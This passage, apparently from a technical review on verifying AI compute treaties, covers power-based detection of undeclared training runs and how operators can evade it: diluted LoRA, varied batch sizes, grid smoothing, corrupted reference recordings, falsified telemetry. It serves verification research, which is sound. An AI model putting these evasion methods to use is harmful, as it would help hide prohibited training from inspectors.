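They suggest three ways to learn the clock speed, but consider none of them ready to deploy against a hostile operator. The chip could report it in a signed message, the operator could agree to lock it at a fixed value, or an antenna near the rack might detect it, because circuits emit radio waves at their switching frequency. A locked clock is a standard feature of data-center GPUs, but the inspectorate would still need proof that the operator had not unlocked it. The figures of 0.34, 0.071 and 0.059 therefore depend on a capability that an inspectorate does not yet have.

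The size of the clock's effect also needs measuring. *FLOP Around and Find Out* tested estimates of training computation on two older V100 GPUs and found that lowering the GPUs' power limit did not make the estimates less accurate. The experiment was small and used only one model configuration, but it is a reason to test the assumed factor of 1.5 on the chips an agreement would cover.

### Training's extra energy per token

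The extra computation that training needs per token (a word or part of a word) does not by itself offer a way around these limits, because a power meter, like the NVML counters, does not measure how many tokens the chip processed. For each token, a model with n parameters needs about 2n operations in inference and 6n in training. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the energy rises in the same proportion, and they count this threefold difference as the inspectorate's long-run advantage.

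The ratio of three can also disappear when the chip generates text. *Position* (2026) gives a typical inference energy use of 3 to 4 joules per token for a model with about 65 billion parameters, though this varies widely with the workload and software. Since each token takes about 130 billion operations, this comes to 23 to 31 picojoules per operation, more than ten times the highest figure for 16-bit work in Kimpson and colleagues' tests. Scher and Thiergart explain that memory speed limits token generation more than arithmetic does. The chip spends much of its time and energy fetching the model's parameters.

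Training the same model on one token would take about 390 billion operations. An A100 that draws 400 watts and runs at 40 percent of its peak speed uses 3.2 picojoules per operation, or about 1.2 joules for the token. The comparison is rough, because the inference figure may come from different hardware and the training estimate leaves out the network and the rest of the server. But it shows that training on a token can take less energy than generating one.

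The argument does establish a minimum amount of energy for hidden training. At 2.53 picojoules per operation, 10^24 operations require about 700 megawatt-hours. The operator has to fit that energy into a total that the inspectorate will accept, and β measures how much room there is. A site that draws 100 megawatts uses 72,000 megawatt-hours in 30 days, so the hidden run would account for about 1 percent of that. A 5 percent error in estimating the power used for cooling and other equipment, as in the earlier example, would be enough to conceal it.

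Results from cooperative tests look much better because the researchers already know most of what an inspectorate would have to find out. *TokenJoule* (2026) describes a model that predicts the energy use of known jobs with an average error of 3.0 percent for training and 6.8 percent for inference on a server with eight A100s.

*FLOP Around and Find Out* works in the other direction, estimating operations from energy. Its author measured 88 configurations of a language-model training script, used two-thirds of them to calibrate an estimator and tested it on the rest. Power readings alone gave a typical error of 12.9 percent. Adding readings of memory and network traffic made a simple formula less accurate, but a small neural network that used all three reduced the error to 10.4 percent.

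All 88 configurations were training runs in a 16-bit format that kept the GPUs busy at least 80 percent of the time, so the energy per operation varied little. When the author designed training runs to mislead the estimator, the typical error rose to about 25 percent under the strongest strategy. In the worst case, the estimate was 41 percent below the job's actual number of operations. This figure is unrelated to Kimpson and colleagues' 0.41, which is a share of the chip's total capacity.

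| Question | Best available answer | What the inspectorate must already know |
|---|---|---|
| How much energy should this job use? | Within about 3 to 7 percent on average | The program, its settings and the hardware |
| How many operations did this training run need? | Within about 10 to 13 percent for half of honest runs | That it was training, and in which format |
| Does training on a text cost more than processing it once? | Yes, about three times as many operations | The number of tokens |
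| How many operations could one A100 hide? | Between 0.41 and 1.16 times its capacity in the worst case | That the declared work ran, and in which format |

None of these results identifies the kind of work a chip is doing from the pattern of its electricity use over time, as Kimpson's current probe is meant to do. An inspectorate might recognize hidden training from that pattern even when the energy total is consistent with the declaration.

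### From one chip to a data center

Kimpson and colleagues' formula applies to any chip, but all their measurements come from one model, the 80-gigabyte A100. Newer accelerators use different formats, voltages and cooling, so an inspectorate would need to repeat the tests on each type it monitors.

The researchers also read the energy from the A100's own counter. They could trust its readings because nobody was trying to falsify them, although its accuracy under bursty loads is uncertain. A sealed meter outside the chip would not rely on the operator's software, but it would also measure power supply losses and perhaps fans and cooling, which would widen the overhead range. If this added 50 watts of uncertainty per chip, the lowest bound in the table would roughly double, from 0.059 to 0.12.

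The unmeasured effect of the clock could also make the true bound higher than 1.16. But the assumption that the operator can reach every extreme at once probably makes the 1.16 figure too high. The researchers do not know which effect is larger.

There is no equivalent bound for a whole data center. Multiplying the result for one A100 by the number of chips, as in the examples above, shows the scale but isn't a proof. The operator can decide how to divide the declared work among its chips, and each chip has its own spare time and energy. For example, if half the chips run declared work at full capacity and the other half are idle, the average declared use is 50 percent, for which the one-chip formula gives a bound of 1.0. The busy chips have no time for hidden work, but if the inspectorate has only one meter for the whole group, the idle chips could use energy saved on the busy ones. Separate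 meters would prevent this transfer, because each chip's energy would have to match its own declaration. Kimpson and colleagues leave the calculation for a group of chips as an open problem.

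## Detecting undeclared training with an external meter

Kimpson and colleagues showed in their paper on covert compute that an energy total only weakly limits how much computation an operator can hide. But a meter can also record power from moment to moment, and training makes it rise and fall in a repeating pattern. Researchers have looked for this pattern in the supply current of a single accelerator and in simulated power readings from a whole data center.

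### The optimizer update and the communication pause

On one accelerator, a training step has three parts. The forward pass runs examples through the model, the backward pass calculates how each parameter should change, and the optimizer update makes the changes. Inference needs only forward passes. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the optimizer update is the most recognizable part of training. They expect memory speed to limit the update, because the chip mostly moves parameters in and out of memory and does little arithmetic. The current therefore briefly fluctuates less. Almost all the fluctuation in their recordings was below 20,000 cycles a second, and the parts of a training step differed most below 200 cycles a second.

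In a cluster, the pause to exchange results is much easier to see. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) includes readings from a large training job on racks of H100s. The paper explains that a GPU can draw nearly its rated maximum while computing and little more than its idle power while communicating. Since thousands of GPUs switch between the two at the same time, the swings are visible at the rack, the data center and even the power grid. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins et al., 2026) estimates that a job using 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating.

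The cycle can be shorter or much longer than a second. Choukse and colleagues measured most of the fluctuation at between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second, but they say drops in power can also be tens of seconds apart. In the trace that Jensen and colleagues used to test their equipment, the largest dips came about every 22 seconds. A detector that searches only near one cycle a second might miss a run with a cycle that long.

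### Recognizing training or recognizing declared work

In the first of two approaches Scher and Thiergart described for using signals like these, an inspectorate fits a classifier to labeled examples of training and other work, as Rahman and Tajdari did with telemetry, and then applies it to the operator's chips. Scher and Thiergart thought a state could easily fool many such classifiers, for instance by accepting training that runs 20 percent slower.

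The alternative, which Kimpson calls a signature check, compares the signal with a recording of permitted work. An inspector with temporary access to the operator's code first confirms that the chips are running an approved job and records the signal. The inspector then only has to check that the signal stays close to the recording, and reviews the code again if the signal or the operator's usual work changes. To escape detection, hidden training would have to look like the declared work, which is harder than looking unlike training.

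Scher and Thiergart did not know how stable these signatures would be, or how an inspector could be sure of seeing the code that was really running. Kimpson reports that Baker and colleagues proposed recording the signatures on the inspectorate's own chips. The operator could not interfere with those recordings, but they might not match the operator's hardware.

### A classifier for one H200

Gargiulo and Kulp used the classifier approach. They clamped a Rogowski coil around the auxiliary supply of one H200 and took about 10 million samples a second for five seconds at a time.

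Of the 930 recordings of ordinary work, 680 came from 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each of which ran inference and three forms of training ten times. The other 250 covered 25 non-AI activities, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and idling. The classifier first separates AI work from other activity, then training from inference. It uses 30 measurements, most of which describe how the fluctuations are spread across frequencies.

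The classifier was right 97 percent of the time on models it had not been trained on, compared with 55 percent for always answering "training." Accuracy was still about 95 percent when the researchers cut the sampling rate to 38,000 samples per second, so a much cheaper instrument might be good enough.

They then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, ten for each disguise on each model. The table shows how much of this training the classifier detected. Each range is a 95 percent confidence interval based on the variation among the 17 models.

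| Disguise | Classifier fitted only to ordinary work | Classifier also fitted to the other three disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer update split up among inference | 100% | 100% |
| Throttled training | 74–92% | 100% |
| Training steps diluted with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| LoRA steps diluted with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| Diluted LoRA, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

Diluted LoRA was the hardest to detect because LoRA changes few parameters, which makes its update short. The update took up only about 1 percent of each five-second recording, but the classifier's measurements describe the whole recording. Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier had similar trouble with this kind of disguise.

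The added rule looks for the update. It compares the quietest 20 milliseconds with the recording's typical level and checks that most of the remaining fluctuation is slow, which distinguishes an update from an idle pause. When Gargiulo and Kulp added the rule to the classifier fitted to the other three disguises, a fall of 32 percent below the typical level was enough to trigger it. In a typical diluted-LoRA recording, the signal fell 68 percent.

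The result of at least 98 percent does not show how well the detector would handle an unfamiliar disguise, because Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for diluted LoRA. They also chose the threshold so that the rule added no false alarms on their ordinary recordings. When they set the threshold using only some of those recordings and tested it on the rest, the rule did add false alarms.

### What the disguises cost

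Gargiulo and Kulp report how much the disguises slowed training for four of the models. Training speed fell by 28 to 69 percent compared with ordinary full fine-tuning, so the same training takes about 1.4 to 3.2 times as long. Diluted LoRA reduced speed by 34 to 69 percent. Splitting up the update reduced it by 28 to 56 percent, and the classifier still detected the split updates every time.

These figures may overstate the burden on a company that also serves customers, because the inference it uses to dilute training could be work it had to do anyway. Its training would still need more chips or more time, but the inference would not be wasted.

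### What the classifier had not seen

Every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. For three of the models, Gargiulo and Kulp shortened one form of training so that a whole cycle would fit into five seconds. A larger model could take more than five seconds between updates, and the study does not show how the classifier would label a training recording without one. The inference recordings covered processing prompts but not generating answers, which is a large part of any commercial service's work. All the recordings came from one GPU.

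Kimpson later fitted two classifiers to Gargiulo and Kulp's published data and tested them on a separate set of H200 recordings. The classifier fitted to data that included disguised training flagged every window of declared prompt processing as training. The one fitted only to ordinary work flagged 2.4 percent of those windows, but it missed all of a hidden training run. The first classifier's false positives may have occurred because much of the disguised data consists of inference labeled as training, which could lead a classifier to flag ordinary inference too.

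Kimpson's versions may be less accurate than the originals, since the same method reached 91 percent rather than 97 on Gargiulo and Kulp's own data. But an inspectorate could not have told from the fitting data which mistake to expect on new work.

### Recording only permitted work

Kimpson's study tested a signature check on one H200, using 62 runs totaling 23.4 hours. The declared work was prompt processing, answer generation and idling, all with one small language model. The other runs included undisguised training, non-AI work and training disguised in five ways. The disguises were alternating training with inference, running both at once, varying the timing of training steps, padding the steps, and lowering the chip's power limit.

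The check uses an isolation forest, a method that repeatedly splits data at random. An unusual window of data tends to be isolated after only a few splits, which gives it a high score. Kimpson fitted the forest to declared work alone, then set the alarm threshold so that 5 percent of the windows in separate recordings of declared work scored above it. The two sets of recordings together form the reference.

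With a complete reference, the signature check flagged at least 99.9 percent of the training windows in every group of disguises. A classifier that had learned from examples of training on the same chip did nearly as well, though its weakest result was 76 percent, on a run with varied timing. The main advantage of the signature check is therefore that it needs no examples of cheating.

Kimpson also ran the check as a continuous monitor. It examined a new five-second window every second and raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. On the test day, 192 episodes of training, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, alternated with declared inference. The recording cut four short, and the monitor detected the other 188. These include 47 that began while an alarm was already active. For those that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds, about as long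 as the monitor takes to examine three windows.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, during the 8.35 hours when the chip was idle. It raised none during 28 minutes of answer generation, but that test was too short to rule out a rate as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour. The test day included no declared prompt processing.

Even a low false-alarm rate would be a problem at a large site. If each of the 67,000 accelerators in the earlier 100-megawatt example raised one false alarm every 8.35 hours, inspectors would receive about 8,000 alarms an hour.

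### Loud and silent failures

The signature check depends on its reference, which can be incomplete even if nobody cheats. For example, an operator might declare prompt processing, answer generation and idling, while the inspectors record only answer generation. Kimpson tested what happens when the reference omits declared work or includes training.

| Problem with the reference | Effect on the monitor | What the inspectorate sees |
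|---|---|---|
| Declared work is missing from both sets | It flags that work as undeclared | Almost constant alarms while the work runs |
| Declared work is in the threshold set but not the fitting set | The threshold rises and hidden training passes | No warning |
| Training is in the threshold set | The threshold rises and some hidden training passes | No warning |
| Training is in the fitting set | The monitor treats similar training as normal | No warning |

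When both sets contained only answer generation, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. Kimpson calls this a *loud* failure because the monitor is useless but the inspectors can tell that something is wrong.

Adding idle recordings only to the threshold set made the monitor fail silently. The forest had not been trained on idle recordings, so it gave them very high scores, which raised the threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on declared work. The higher threshold also stopped the alarms on prompt processing, which was still missing from both sets. Those alarms would have revealed the problem.

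A corrupted reference fails silently for similar reasons. In the earlier example, the 18 windows of training that Kimpson added made up 5 percent of the threshold set. The threshold is the score that 5 percent of windows in that set exceed, so it rose into the range of scores typical of training.

Including training in the fitting set does not change the threshold, but it lowers the scores of similar training. Kimpson added 50 windows of training to 680 windows of declared work, and the monitor then flagged none of a separate full fine-tuning run but still flagged all of a LoRA run. Hiding training that ran alongside inference took far more contamination, about 60 percent of the fitting set.

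### Testing the monitor with known training

A monitor that raises no alarms might be working well or unable to detect training. Inspectors can test it by having the chip run a job that they know is training. The working monitor flagged all of this training, while the one whose threshold had risen because of the idle recordings flagged only 0.17 percent, so one test run would have exposed the fault.

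The same test would not have revealed the 18 windows of training in the threshold set. Ordinary training looks so different from inference that nearly all of it scored above even the higher threshold. The hidden run that the monitor missed took place alongside inference, so it looked more like the declared work. A test run can reveal such a fault only if it resembles the declared work as closely as the hidden training would. The inspectorate therefore has to think of possible disguises after all, but it uses them to test the monitor, not to fit it.

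It also has to prevent the operator from training while inspectors record the reference. Kimpson compares this to verifying nuclear warheads against a template, where the hardest part is proving that the template warhead is real. The recordings should also cover several days, because in a rough test, a reference based on about four minutes of answer generation flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days.

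An alarm means only that the work differed from what was declared. During undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. It also flagged a run that performed the computations of training but discarded every update, so no model was trained. Kimpson suggests treating an alarm like an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which inspectors investigate before anyone alleges a violation.

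Nobody has tested this check against an operator that adapts its disguise to the detector, and Kimpson did not test diluted LoRA. The margin may be small, because the least suspicious window of one hidden run scored 0.658, against a threshold of 0.629. An operator that serves many models would also have to let inspectors record every kind of work it declares, and Kimpson did not measure how quickly that task would grow.

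### Following the cycle from a facility meter

In their study of facility power, Kimpson and colleagues looked for the cluster's repeating cycle in simulated readings from a meter much farther from the chips, because measurements from large facilities are proprietary. Their model of training comes from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). In this model, a cycle typically takes between two-thirds of a second and two seconds, and power falls by about 30 percent during communication. Jensen and colleagues describe drops of about 80 percent, so the simulation may make training harder to detect than it really is.

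The model of inference is less certain. Ko and Zhu did not provide one, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own from published descriptions of serving software. The detector's false-alarm rate depends on this model, which they have not checked against measured power.

The simulated site has one large training run that accounts for 90 percent of the AI work's peak power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs share the rest. In the version without a violation, inference replaces the large run.

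Finding a cycle of constant length would be simple, but real cycles drift. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so an overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow the whole run. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of simulated runs without drift and only 23 percent with moderate drift. Kimpson and colleagues therefore built a tracker that can follow a changing frequency:

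1. It divides five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames, each 16 seconds long.
2. In each frame, it measures the strength of the fluctuations at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
3. It compares each strength with the median for that frame, so that a general rise in power does not look like a cycle.
4. It picks one frequency in each frame to form the strongest path, with a penalty for every change of frequency.
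5. It reports training if the path's score is above a threshold that only 1 percent of traces without the large run exceed.

The score is

score = (total contrast − total frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

Contrast is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a fluctuation's strength to the frame's median. Moving to a neighboring frequency subtracts one point from the score, so the move is worthwhile only if the fluctuation there is at least 2.7 times as strong. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best path without trying every combination. Sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers also use it to follow drifting signals.

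Inference can also cause large fluctuations, but in the simulation these fluctuations jump between frequencies, so no slowly changing path stays strong. In one example, the best path through inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

With a meter that took 20 readings a second, the tracker detected every simulated run when the drift was small or moderate, and 96 percent when the drift was greatest. At two readings a second, it still detected close to 100 percent of ordinary runs.

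The tracker also detected every run when the researchers reduced the large run's share of peak power to as little as 20 percent. But a serious violation could use a much smaller share. A thousand H100s running at half speed could reach the draft treaty's 10^24 limit in 23 days on about 1.5 percent of a 100-megawatt site's power. The simulation did not test a share that small, and a meter on each row of racks would have a better chance of detecting such a run.

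### Hiding from the facility meter

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways to disguise the cycle, at 46 settings in all. The tracker detected at least 95 percent of runs at 43 of those settings. Inserting random pauses hid at most 24 percent of runs, at a setting that made training take about 2.6 times as long.

The most effective method was to vary how much data the chips process in each step. This does not necessarily slow the chips, but it makes training less efficient, because doubling the data in a step does not double what the model learns. The researchers tested two extreme forms of this method.

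| | Some very long steps, which raise the average | Varied steps with an unchanged average |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows missed | 55% | 73% |
| Runs detected within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs detected within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs detected within a day | 100% | 87% |
| Extra computation to train an equally good model | 267% | 93% |

The form that hid training better also had much lower overhead. Better tuning reduced that overhead to 81 percent. At 93 percent, the 23-day run would take about 45 days, which a state might well accept. The additional operations would also count toward a limit on computation and increase the site's energy use. The overhead estimates come from a 30-million-parameter model on one A100, and nobody knows whether they hold for frontier training.

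The results for whole days combine many windows. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate would cause about three false alarms a day at an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues instead keep a running total that starts at 1. They compare each window with 5,000 simulated windows from a site without the large run, and multiply the total by

1 ÷ (2√p)

where p is approximately the share of simulated windows that score at least as high. A typical window, with p near 0.5, reduces the total by about 30 percent. One that outscores all 5,000 multiplies it by about 35. An alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000, so two such windows in a row can be enough. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this happened three times.

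Of 200 runs that used the more effective disguise, about 26 went undetected for a full day. For 25 of the 200, the running total did not tend to grow, so this test would not have flagged them however long the inspectors watched.

### Other work with the same cycle

The facility meter detects a periodic schedule, whatever the chips are computing. Kimpson and colleagues demonstrated this with five simulated loads that train no model: a run that discards its updates, a calculation of parameter changes that are never applied, a repeating non-AI program, a power controller that switches on and off, and inference requests that arrive in regular bursts. They tried two classifiers that used the tracker's score along with other measurements of the trace, and a third that used the shape of the power waveform. All three misclassified each load as training in at least 97 percent of cases.

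If two jobs produce the same power trace, no software can tell them apart from that trace alone. An operator hiding training has little reason to make other work look like training, so the practical danger is false accusations. For example, a large batch of ordinary inference might repeat the same calculation at regular intervals, as training does.

Inspectors could list each facility's known cycles and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference from their own equipment. But an operator that knew the list could adjust its training to match one of those cycles. The tracker also cannot determine whether a cycle comes from a prohibited run or a smaller, permitted one.

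Conversely, some training has no steady cycle. The three classifiers detected between 47 and 100 percent of simulated training runs in which the chips did not wait for one another.

### Smoothing for the power grid

Utilities may require data centers to reduce the power swings that a facility meter would detect. Choukse and colleagues describe rules that limit fluctuations, for example those between 0.1 and 20 cycles a second. That range includes every frequency the tracker searches, so an operator could weaken the signal by following the utility's rules.

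The equipment is already in development. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that combines a battery with electrical filters. When a rack's power fell suddenly by 80 percent, the power drawn from the supply changed gradually over 30 seconds or more. Choukse and colleagues simulated NVIDIA's chip-level smoothing with a floor at 90 percent of maximum power. The power swings became much smaller, but energy use rose by 10.5 percent. They recommend combining smoothing on the GPUs with batteries in the racks.

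Chip-level smoothing could affect even a probe on an accelerator's own cable, and neither single-GPU study reports testing it.

A site that runs several training jobs can also reduce the swings in its total power by starting the jobs at different times. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) explains that if jobs have a one-second power cycle, delaying one by half a second lines up its peaks with another's dips, so they partly cancel. Random delays cut the typical variation in total power from 0.93 to 0.55 megawatts, and coordinated delays cut it to 0.49. Staggering jobs would not hide a single synchronized run, because its chips have to work in step.

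### The three studies compared

| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metering point | Supply cable of one H200 | Supply cable of one H200 | Simulated facility feed |
| Data | 1,610 five-second recordings | 23.4 hours of recordings | Simulated five-minute and 24-hour traces |
| What the detector learns or looks for | Examples of training and other work | Declared work only | A slowly drifting cycle |
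| False alarms | About 3% of ordinary recordings misclassified in some way, with no continuous monitoring | One in 8.8 hours, mostly idle | Set at 1% per five-minute window, or 0.1% per run |
| Main untested conditions | Other chips, answer generation, steps longer than five seconds | Adaptive operators, diluted LoRA, many declared models | Real facility data, complete smoothing, runs that use a small share of the site |

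The single-GPU results are based on real measurements, while those for the facility meter depend on a simulation. To connect the two, researchers would need to measure a large training run simultaneously at the chips and at an external meter. Kimpson and colleagues plan to record multi-GPU training with an external meter but do not yet have the equipment.

Rahman is preparing a smaller experiment. Its project page on the funding site Manifund lists six consumer GPUs, a Rogowski coil, magnetic and temperature sensors, microphones and a thermal camera. Rahman says the experiment adds external sensors because an operator could falsify the telemetry used in the earlier study. The page reports no results yet.

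## Comparing the operator's records with the meter

An inspectorate can also use a meter for something simpler than finding the rhythm of training. It can add up the power that the operator reports for every machine behind the meter and check whether the total matches the meter's reading. The comparison has five steps:

1. The operator commits to its records before it receives the meter's readings.
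2. The two sides align their clocks.
3. The inspectorate calculates what the meter should have read if the records are true.
4. It compares the difference with the uncertainty in that calculation.
5. If the difference is too large, it investigates in stages that both sides agreed on in advance.

### Committing to the records and aligning the clocks

An operator that already knows the meter's total can adjust its own figures to match, which is why the IAEA withholds shared readings until it has the operator's declaration. Hashes allow a stricter version of this rule, in which the operator first sends the inspectorate only a hash of its records. When the operator later hands over the records, the inspectorate hashes them too, and a change to even one digit would give a different hash. The operator should add a long random number to the records before hashing them, because otherwise the inspectorate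 could test guesses about their contents against the hash.

The operator's records must contain enough detail for someone else to recalculate the total. They must include each accelerator's serial number, its energy-counter readings at the start and end of the period, the power of the other equipment, the driver versions, any repairs, and the jobs that ran.

An operator with its own meter on the same cable can work out the total without waiting for the inspectorate. It could then adjust its logs until it submits a hash of them, so hashing hourly instead of monthly would cut the time available from a month to an hour. The operator could still alter readings as they arrive, so the inspectorate still has to check some machines with an outside instrument.

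The two sets of readings must also cover the same period. *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021) studied Summit, a machine with 4,626 servers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A collection point timestamped the servers' power readings an average of 2.5 seconds late, and up to 5 seconds. The researchers averaged the readings over ten seconds before comparing them with those from meters on the main switchboards.

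A five-second offset between the two records hardly affects a monthly total, but if a site's load jumps from 400 to 900 kilowatts, it can change a one-minute average by about 42 kilowatts. Inspectors can measure the offset by asking the operator to switch on a large load at a time the inspectors choose, then comparing when the jump appears in each record.

### A gap of 45 kilowatts

Suppose a group of racks contains 1,000 accelerators that report an average of 600 watts each. The operator declares another 250 kilowatts for processors, network switches, fans and other equipment in the racks. The power supplies are 95 percent efficient, so a meter on the racks' input should read

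(1,000 × 0.6 + 250) ÷ 0.95 ≈ 895 kilowatts

It reads 940.

The significance of the extra 45 kilowatts depends on the standard uncertainty of each figure, which is one standard deviation of its error. An uncertainty of 5 percent on the accelerators' total is 30 kilowatts, and 10 percent on the rest is 25 kilowatts. If the two errors are unrelated, they combine to √(30² + 25²), or about 39 kilowatts. Dividing by the efficiency gives 41 kilowatts at the meter, so the gap is only 1.1 standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, an honest operator would have a gap at least this large, in this direction, in about one comparison out of seven.

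If calibration reduced the uncertainties to 1 and 2 percent without changing the expected reading, the same gap would be 5.5 standard deviations, far too large for ordinary measurement error to explain.

| | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error, accelerators | 30 kW | 6 kW |
| Typical error, other equipment | 25 kW | 5 kW |
| Combined, at the meter | 41 kW | 8.2 kW |
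| Size of the 45 kW gap | 1.1 standard deviations | 5.5 standard deviations |
| Undeclared accelerators needed to reach three standard deviations | 195 | 39 |

The last row assumes that each undeclared accelerator draws 600 watts and ignores the power used by the rest of its server. If the inspectorate set its alarm at three standard deviations, a hidden load of this size would go undetected about half the time. If the accelerators were H100s running at half their peak speed, 195 of them would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in 120 days, and 39 would need about 600 days.

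The sealed meter adds little uncertainty, because its error of 0.2 percent is less than 2 kilowatts. The 95 percent figure for power supply efficiency matters much more. If it is typically off by one percentage point, it adds 9.4 kilowatts of uncertainty and reduces the calibrated result from 5.5 standard deviations to 3.6.

Losses also vary between sites. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) allows 4 percent for power-supply losses at a Meta data center with 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. *Understanding Power and Energy Utilization in Large Scale Production Physics Simulation Codes* (2022) gives 15 percent for power-supply and other losses on the Sierra supercomputer. With losses of 15 percent, the expected reading in the example would be 1,000 kilowatts, and the inspectorate would ask why the meter read lower than that.

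The figure for other equipment also needs to be measured, because equipment ratings don't reliably show actual use. Meta planned for 49.2 kilowatts per GPU rack, but the maximums for all the components add up to 72.1 kilowatts.

Inspectors can calibrate a random sample of accelerators instead of every one. If the cards' errors typically vary by 5 percent, measuring 25 randomly chosen cards would establish the average error to within about 1 percent. Existing instruments are accurate enough for this. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes a test of a server with four H100s, using a calibrated meter accurate to 0.07 percent plus 0.04 percent of its measuring range. But that test measured the power input of the whole server, and inspectors would need access to the cables inside to calibrate individual cards.

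### Errors that all the chips share

The 5 percent in the example is the uncertainty in the accelerators' total. Unrelated errors largely cancel in that total, while shared errors do not, as with the rack meters in the earlier example. If each of the 1,000 chips is typically off by 30 watts, the error in the total is about 0.9 kilowatts when the errors are unrelated and 30 kilowatts when they are shared.

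Real errors are probably a mixture. If the errors of any two chips have a correlation of ρ, the typical percentage error in the total for N chips is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N)

where σ is the typical percentage error of one chip. With σ at 5 percent and 1,000 chips, a correlation of just 0.1 gives an error of 1.6 percent, ten times the error with no correlation. Adding more chips barely reduces it.

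Yang and colleagues found no clear pattern by model or manufacturer in the errors of the cards they measured. They suggest that errors could average out over large numbers of GPUs, but say this is not guaranteed.

Comparisons at large sites require caution. On Summit, the sum of the servers' readings differed from the switchboard meters by 11 percent on average, with the servers reading higher. Independent errors of that size in individual servers' readings would have mostly cancelled out across 4,626 servers, leaving a difference of less than 0.2 percent. The difference also stayed fairly steady while the two sets of readings rose and fell together, which suggests a shared cause. Shin and colleagues did not identify the cause, though they noticed that the difference varied slightly between switchboards.

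Meta found an error in the same direction. Its racks' power supplies consistently reported more power than was measured by either an oscilloscope on the rack's input or the sensors on the panels upstream. Ardestani and colleagues think the likely causes are different averaging methods and power supplies deliberately designed to read high, since a reading that is too low could lead to an overload. They corrected for this by using the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, which matched the panel sensors best. That is adequate for keeping panels below their limits, but an inspectorate adding up energy would need to correct the average reading.

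Telemetry that reads too high can help a dishonest operator. If it overstates the declared machines' power use by 11 percent and the inspectorate does not correct for this, the operator could run undeclared machines that draw 11 percent as much power as the declared ones, and the reported total would match the meter exactly. The inspectorate therefore needs to measure the normal difference between telemetry and meter while it knows which machines are running, then look for departures from it. Any hidden machines that run during this measurement will become part of the normal difference, just as hidden training can corrupt the reference recordings for a current probe.

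Repeating the comparison does not remove a shared error either. Thirty daily comparisons would average out random noise, but the same miscalibrated sensors would affect all of them.

### Innocent and suspicious gaps

Any of several mistakes or lies could explain the 940-kilowatt reading. The accelerators might draw 643 watts each instead of 600, the operator might have left 72 accelerators off its list, or the other equipment might use 293 kilowatts instead of 250.

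An honest operator could easily make the last mistake. In Meta's data center, the cooling racks beside the GPU racks use about 3 percent as much power as the servers. If the operator in the example forgot similar racks, that would explain about 25 kilowatts, more than half the gap. On Sierra, researchers put a temporary meter on one rack's network switches and found that they used about 15 watts per server. The servers' energy records did not include this power.

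Changing the load helps separate the explanations. Suppose the 1,000 accelerators go idle and report 100 watts each. The gap shrinks from 45 kilowatts to about 7.5 if their sensors read low by a constant percentage, but stays at 45 if undeclared machines are still running. The operator could switch those machines off for the test, so inspectors should choose the time and give no warning. They can also plot the meter's readings against the reported power over several weeks of ordinary operation.

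| Cause | How the gap behaves | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor scale error | Rises and falls in proportion to the load | Measure a random sample of cards with an outside instrument |
| Sensor drift | Grows slowly over weeks or months, whatever jobs are running | Repeat the calibration, including that of the sealed meter |
| New driver or averaging method | Starts on the day of an update, on every machine that received it | Compare the version log with an outside meter |
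| Misaligned clocks | Appears when the load changes and mostly cancels over time | Shift one record by a few seconds |
| Missing equipment or wrong losses | Remains when the accelerators are idle, or changes smoothly with load | Meter the switches, fans and power supplies separately |
| Undeclared accelerators | Changes without any matching change in the declared work | Count the machines and switch off the declared ones |
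| Falsified telemetry | May look exactly like a scale error or drift | Make unannounced measurements at several loads |

Falsified telemetry is hard to recognize because an operator can imitate an ordinary fault. Lowering every reading by 7 percent would look like a scale error, though a larger one than most of those Yang and colleagues found. The timing of the errors may be more revealing, because a worn sensor is unlikely to become accurate on the days when inspectors visit, or to fail only when certain jobs are running.

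Inspectors can also compare readings at neighboring points along the power path. *Evaluating the Energy Measurements of the IBM POWER9 On-Chip Controller* (2023) describes a server in which two controllers reported the same total power. Both figures might have come from the same sensors, so their agreement could not confirm the total. The researchers instead compared the total with the power entering the server and with the sum for its components. Similar comparisons at each stage of a data center would help locate where a discrepancy begins.

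A meter reading lower than the operator's records indicate also deserves investigation, because some power may be bypassing the meter, or the operator may be overstating its power use so that it can hide work later.

### Graded follow-up

When there is a gap, the inspectorate should first recheck the clocks, the arithmetic and its own meter. It could then ask the operator for repair and update logs, and after that place portable meters on individual rows. If the gap remained, inspectors could make an unannounced visit to count the machines and switch some of them off. They would report a suspected violation only after taking these steps and finding no technical cause.

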